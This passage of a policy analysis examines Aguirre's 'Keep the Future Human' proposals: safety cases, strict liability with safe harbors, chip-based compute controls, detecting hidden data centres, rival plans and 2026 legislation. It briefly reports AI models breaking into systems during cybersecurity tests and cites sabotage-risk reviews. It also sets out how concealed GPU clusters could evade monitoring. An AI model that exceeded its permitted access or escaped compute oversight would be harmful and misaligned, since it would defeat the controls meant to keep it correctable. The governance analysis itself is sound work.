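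Published attempts so far support the pessimism about numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026, Anthropic also rated the risk from models automating research and development "very low", but METR (2026) found that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic later raised its stated misalignment risk after the break-ins during cybersecurity tests, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Because this rating changed while the arguments behind it stayed the same, it is not a guarantee in Aguirre's sense.

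The reviews themselves are more encouraging, because Anthropic gave METR non-public material and METR was free to publish an unfavourable verdict. The material included an unredacted version of a report on sabotage risk that METR reviewed in March 2026. This is a working example of the independent scrutiny Aguirre wants, except that METR has no power to stop Anthropic from going ahead.

A regulator would also have to guard against safety cases that look better than they are. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but may no longer do so now that companies work under time pressure and AI can generate coherent text. They propose requiring the decision-maker to explain the case, make predictions from it and challenge it. They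 applied the method to a fictional robotics company and designed tests of these abilities, but have not yet given the tests to anyone.

Aguirre's reply to all these difficulties is that if nobody can make the safety case for a system, nobody should build it. Keep the Future Human also argues that if humanity waits until AGI can be made safely, almost everyone still gets the benefits later, whereas a mistake made in haste could be permanent. Aguirre admits that slower medical progress would be a real loss, and people who die in the meantime get no benefit later.

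The reply is strong where the possible harm is extinction, but weaker for lesser harms, because a developer can fail to make a safety case for a system that is in fact safe. On today's evidence, a system with an 80% chance of being harmless looks much the same as one that is certain to be harmless. How much a society should give up to avoid a 20% chance of harm depends on what "major harm" means, which Aguirre leaves the regulator to define.

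### Strict liability and its safe harbors

Under ordinary negligence law, an injured person has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. American law makes an exception for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, where whoever carries out the activity must pay for the harm however careful they were. Aguirre wants legislation to treat the creation and operation of highly general, capable and autonomous AI the same way. Those who create or host the models would be jointly and severally liable, but end users would not. Because this liability covers training as well as operation, a company in Hugging Face's position that suffered a break-in during another company's internal test could recover its losses without proving carelessness, if the model met the definition.

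Executives and board members would be personally liable only if they were at fault through gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and the worst cases would carry criminal penalties.

Judges could also order developers to stop training or operation that endangers the public. Aguirre leaves it to legislation to specify when, and he doesn't say who could apply for an order or what they would have to prove. The reaction to a bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026 shows why these details matter. Under the bill, the US Commerce Department could ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage, Neely (2026) reports in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that the bill arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous model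 than it is now. Aguirre's court orders would reach further, since they cover training and require the risk of public harm to be high rather than imminent.

A developer escapes strict liability, and returns to the ordinary fault-based rules, through any of five safe harbors:

| Safe harbor | What the developer must show |
|---|---|
| Small | Credible estimates of training compute and maximum inference rate |
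| Weak | Performance roughly below human experts at the intended tasks |
| Narrow | A fixed, quite limited range of tasks that it was designed for |
| Passive | Very little ability to act without direct human control, even after modest modification |
| Guaranteed | Proof of safety, or a risk analysis showing negligible expected harm |

An agency, or an auditor it has accredited, must approve a safety case for every safe harbor except the first. The first has a loophole, because an efficient system could be strong in all three properties and still use little enough computation to qualify. Its developer would need approval to train it as AGI but would not be strictly liable for harm it caused. More systems will qualify this way as algorithms improve.

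The safety case that a developer prepares for deployment can also earn it a safe harbor from strict liability. A deployment licence requires risk below an authorised level, while the safe harbor requires negligible risk, so a regulator could license a system that remained under strict liability. Aguirre expects that once regulation is in place, complying with it will be enough to qualify for the safe harbor. That would reward companies for cooperating with the regulator, but it would also shift losses to victims when the regulator made a mistake, because they would have to prove negligence by a company that had done everything the regulator asked.

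Aguirre wants liability first because a legislature can enact it without detailed technical standards. Company consortia, working with governments and nonprofit groups, would then develop the standards as developers sought safe harbors, which would later become lighter regulatory tiers. But until some agency exists to approve safety cases or accredit auditors, a developer could claim only the compute harbor in advance, and courts would have to decide claims to the other harbors case by case.

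### A worked example

Suppose an AI agent with no safe harbor breaks into a hospital's computers and causes $100 million in losses. One company developed the model and another hosts it. Under negligence rules, the hospital must show that either company was careless, and it may recover nothing if both followed normal industry practice. Under Aguirre's rules, the hospital must show only that the system caused the loss and how large the loss was.

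The hospital can then collect the full $100 million from either company. If it collects from the hosting company and a court later assigns 70% of the responsibility to the developer, the hosting company may claim $70 million back. But if the developer has only $20 million, the hosting company recovers just that and ends up paying $80 million, although its own share was $30 million. Hosting companies would therefore have reason to inspect developers' safety work, or to refuse to host models from firms that could not pay, which would be hard on small developers, even careful ones.

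If the damage is $10 billion, and the developer can pay $2 billion and the hosting company $5 billion, both go bankrupt and the victims are still $3 billion short.

### Objections to the liability regime

That shortfall also weakens deterrence. A 1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe is an expected loss of $10 billion to society, but a company with $50 billion in assets can expect to pay only $500 million of it. It would lose money by spending $1 billion to remove the danger. Dean Ball, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, adds that managers tend to ignore such extreme risks, so liability alone gives them only a weak incentive to prevent catastrophe. The threat of prison does not depend on a company's assets, but under Aguirre's rules prosecutors would have to prove serious fault, and an executive who sincerely misjudged the risk might not be criminally liable.

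Compulsory insurance could cover losses beyond a firm's own assets, though Aguirre does not require it. Insurers would need a probability of catastrophe to set a price, but Hyperdimensional finds no good quantitative models of catastrophic AI risk. Developers lack the same probability for their safety cases. Hyperdimensional suggests that collective schemes like the nuclear industry's, which has federal support, may work in the long run.

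Victims must still prove causation under strict liability. This is manageable when an agent leaves traces on a hospital's network, but much harder when a criminal has combined a model's advice with textbooks and other models, and the developer holds the only logs. Aguirre expects developers to keep better records so they can claim safe harbors, but a developer that claims none has an incentive to keep worse records. Requiring developers to keep logs and disclose them to claimants would do more to fix this problem than strict liability does.

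Critics who prefer fault-based rules think it unfair to make a developer pay for harm after it has taken every reasonable precaution. They add that courts have reserved the "abnormally dangerous" label for activities whose dangers were familiar and undisputed, while experts still disagree about AI. That second objection would matter in court, but a legislature can extend the category. A better argument is that imposing demanding duties of care, and requiring developers to prove they met them, could create much the same incentive without making careful developers liable.

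The Center for Humane Technology's *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use* is a milder proposal of this type. Under it, a court would weigh the likelihood and severity of the harm against the burden of a safer design. The court would presume that a developer had acted reasonably if it had tested its systems, reduced the risks and published the required information. The claimant could rebut this presumption with proof.

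Fault-based rules work well when people know what reasonable care looks like. People largely don't know this for frontier agents, and a company could defend itself by showing that its competitors were no more careful. Strict liability therefore seems the better rule for ordinary harm to bystanders, at least until standards exist. The choice matters much less for catastrophes, because the company could not pay the damages under either rule.

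### The law in 2026

The European Union has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, and the year's incidents with AI agents have led to renewed calls for a replacement (Jahangir, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, 2026). In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists inadequate liability and redress among ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. American developers can already be sued under ordinary tort law, but courts are still working out how it applies to AI.

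Two proposals in Congress would go further. The CLAIM Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would lower the barriers to lawsuits against AI developers by outsiders, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, is closer to Aguirre's regime. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

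## How the proposal has been received, and whether it could be enforced

Three public figures endorse *Keep the Future Human* on Aguirre's website for the essay. Brad Carson, a former US congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls it "a compelling and vital path forward". The computer scientist Jaron Lanier calls it "the most actionable approach to AI". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, agrees with Aguirre that building AGI would be suicidal and that people can have the benefits without it. None of the three mentions safety cases or approval before training, so their endorsements are stronger evidence of support for his aim than for his licensing scheme.

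There is little detailed criticism of the essay by name. The closest examination is *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight plans for controlling AI hardware but considers only whether they are technically enforceable.

### Objections to licensing in general

Critics of AI licensing have raised several objections that also apply to Aguirre's plan, though they weren't writing about it. One is that licences protect incumbents, because large companies can afford the lawyers and auditors and may help to write the rules. Aguirre notes that AI companies nearly always oppose any particular regulation, which suggests that they don't expect to gain from it. He also argues that startups should fear AGI more than rules, since a few dominant companies would use it to "eat all of the startups as a snack". That is a fair reply to investors, but a small developer with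 an RT-2 model would still need approval in every country where people can use it.

Others worry about the power licensing gives governments. Aguirre concedes that, within a country, his chip controls look "a lot like a nationalization of computation", but he thinks this is safer than a merger between governments and the leading AI companies. He would give the overseer access to usage data but not to models, and suggests that several parties might have to sign each permission to compute. Requiring several signatures would be a real safeguard, but his plan makes it optional. By default, the company that sells the chips would be able to switch them off.

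A third objection is that China would overtake a country that licensed its own developers. Aguirre answers that nobody could control a superintelligence, so the race only decides "which nation superintelligence gets first". This won't persuade a government that expects to keep control. His fallback is that the United States could lift its pause if other countries refused to join. It would have to decide quickly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

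Aguirre answers the complaint that regulation harms innovation by saying that good regulation "just changes the direction, not amount, of innovation", but he offers no evidence. He has more support for a weaker claim, that Tool AI would deliver most of the benefits. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of economic growth. This is one economist's judgement, and even if Webb is right, companies that sell autonomous general agents would lose business.

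Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, prefer a halt over licensing because, they argue, nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". A regulator that can't tell whether a system is safe may approve an unsafe one. A flat prohibition would probably also be easier to maintain, because even if Aguirre's licence worked as a ban in practice, the regulator would have to keep refusing applications one at a time while companies and politicians pressed it to approve them.

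### How chips would enforce the rules

Aguirre's enforcement plan depends on how few companies make AI hardware. Only ASML makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures the vast majority of those chips, and Nvidia, AMD, Google and a few others design the hardware. By regulating these companies, governments could reach most of the world's AI computing power without monitoring ordinary computer users.

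Each chip would use its own secret cryptographic key to sign messages to a "governor", the party that grants permission to compute. The governor could check the chip's location by timing its replies. If a signed reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, because the signal has to travel both ways and can't exceed the speed of light. Chips could also be designed to connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. Chips would have to keep renewing their permissions, which also serve as Aguirre's off switch, and each permission could cover a fixed amount of computation.

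Aguirre would introduce these controls in four phases:

1. The US government asks companies that operate in the United States or use American-made chips to stop any new training run above the cap.
2. Within about a year, developers register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP with a US agency. Clusters capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s need regular permission from a governor.
3. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips create an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members restrict exports of advanced chips to non-members.
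4. Chips report their use directly to the agency, which agrees limits with its members. Those limits then have legal force in each member country.

Aguirre believes current chips already have the hardware needed for a first version. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) is more cautious. Nvidia's H100 has counters that track FLOP, but they were built for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware. Tamper-resistant metering still needs research. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it, and another four years before enough of the world's chips would have it. If work had begun when Aguirre published the essay, enough chips would have it sometime between late 2030 and early 2033.

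Regulators have simpler tools in the meantime. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses, for how long and with how much power. Ansari reports that classifiers using this data have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. A country could therefore start licensing companies that cooperate. Verifying an agreement between rivals is much harder, because each side would have to assume the other might cheat.

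### Finding hidden computers

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing violations at monitored sites, making sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding undeclared sites. They present this as a taxonomy and do not test it experimentally.

For monitored sites, they list off switches, developer licences, cryptographic proof of what a developer trained, and approval before training, which three of the other seven plans also include. For new chips, they list Aguirre's production tracking, location registry and usage reports, but leave out the export controls in his third phase. For undeclared sites, they list no measures in his plan, whereas six of the others propose methods such as satellite surveillance or whistleblower protection.

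The omission matters more for chips already sold than for future ones, because a chip that needs regular permission is useless in a secret data centre. Aguirre suggests that software updates could add many of the controls to existing hardware, but an owner who wanted to hide chips would not install the updates. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million have been traced to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

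A site with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which satellites can usually spot. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of satellite images. Its classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed every smaller one, though intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

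How much damage a hidden site could do depends on the cap. At Aguirre's rate of about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for 1,000 H100s, a cluster running at full speed would need these times:

| Hidden cluster | To reach 10²⁷ FLOP | To reach 10²⁵ FLOP | To reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 3.2 years | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 1,000 H100s | 32 years | 116 days | 12 days |
| 100 H100s | 317 years | 3.2 years | 116 days |

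In practice, training would take perhaps three times as long. So at Aguirre's starting cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, a site small enough to escape detection by satellite poses little threat. But if the agency lowered the cap to 10²⁵ FLOP to keep up with better algorithms, 1,000 hidden chips could exceed it within a year. Finding hidden sites therefore becomes more important to his plan over time, which fits Koopmanschap and Barten's expectation that detection will fail first as thresholds fall.

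Deliberate concealment could cause the problem sooner. The same researchers cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A site with 100,000 could exceed even the original cap in 116 days at full speed. Their analysis also doesn't address what governments would do to a country they caught in a violation.

### Rival plans

Two of the other plans also combine a cap with approval before training:

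| Plan | Training prohibited above | Lower training threshold | Speed prohibited above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP, registration | 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP, licence | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP, approval and monitoring | No limit |

Koopmanschap and Barten, who collected these figures, describe Aguirre's lower threshold as a licensing rule too. But Aguirre's essay requires only registration for a run above 10²⁵ FLOP, because approval depends on the risk tier.

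*A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, has the same training cap as Aguirre's plan but would send all frontier development through one international body. Aguirre describes it as more centralised than his own plan and more reliant on categorical bans. He would also endorse it, but thinks it would take even more political will and coordination.

Scher and colleagues set their cap a thousand times lower than Aguirre's. Some existing models already exceed it, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training algorithms, which Aguirre's cap would hardly slow, and would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule could affect university laboratories and small companies that Aguirre's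 proposal would not.

They accept that their agreement would give up useful AI, end the United States' lead, risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian control. They also accept that the political will for it does not yet exist. Their plan offers more protection against superintelligence than Aguirre's if inspectors can find the hidden chips. The table of training times suggests that finding them would be hard from the first day, since a hundred chips in a container, running at full speed, could exceed the plan's cap in under four months.

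### Existing laws and pending bills

As of December 2026, the law is much weaker than any of these plans. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the same threshold at which Aguirre's proposal would require reporting. According to Ansari, the developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. It does not need a regulator's permission to train. Aguirre objects that the Act restricts only the deployment of dangerous systems in Europe, not their development, that it exempts military AI, and that Europe has little power to enforce it against American companies.

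American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for such reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of these requirements makes developers wait for approval before training or releasing a model.

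Senate negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Anthropic's draft bill, which uses a test of imminent catastrophe, would cover the use of a model as well as its release. With a power to block, the government would have to find the danger and act in time, whereas under Aguirre's plan an RT-3 developer could not start training until the regulator approved.

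The American bill closest to Aguirre's proposal is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. It would also ban superintelligence, which it defines to include systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Aguirre would call many such systems AGI and let a regulator license them.

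### What Aguirre and the Institute have asked for since

In 2024 the Future of Life Institute recommended licences for the most advanced general-purpose systems. Developers would have to prove that a system was suitable for release, and auditors would have the authority to prohibit release. Aguirre's later essay added a requirement for approval before training.

Aguirre has since repeated that demand as the Institute's president. His *Statement* (2026), issued during the United Nations debates on 24 September, calls on every country to make companies guarantee that their systems are safe and controllable "both pre-development and pre-release". This is the stricter of the essay's two rules for training. The statement also calls for a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, and for criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm.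 It doesn't mention compute caps.

That week 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control, but President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. Without American support, the third and fourth phases of Aguirre's enforcement plan cannot begin. According to the Future of Life Institute Podcast, his later essay series, *A Better Path for AI*, still calls for international cooperation, as well as liability and limits on access.

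On 4 December 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a draft bill by Hamza Chaudhry, who had commented on the manuscript of Aguirre's essay. According to the Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act* page, the bill would provide for independent safety testing before dangerous systems "are used or deployed" and ban the most dangerous outright. Testing before use could cover a model that a company runs only internally, but it would come too late for anything a model does during training, as in OpenAI's case in May.
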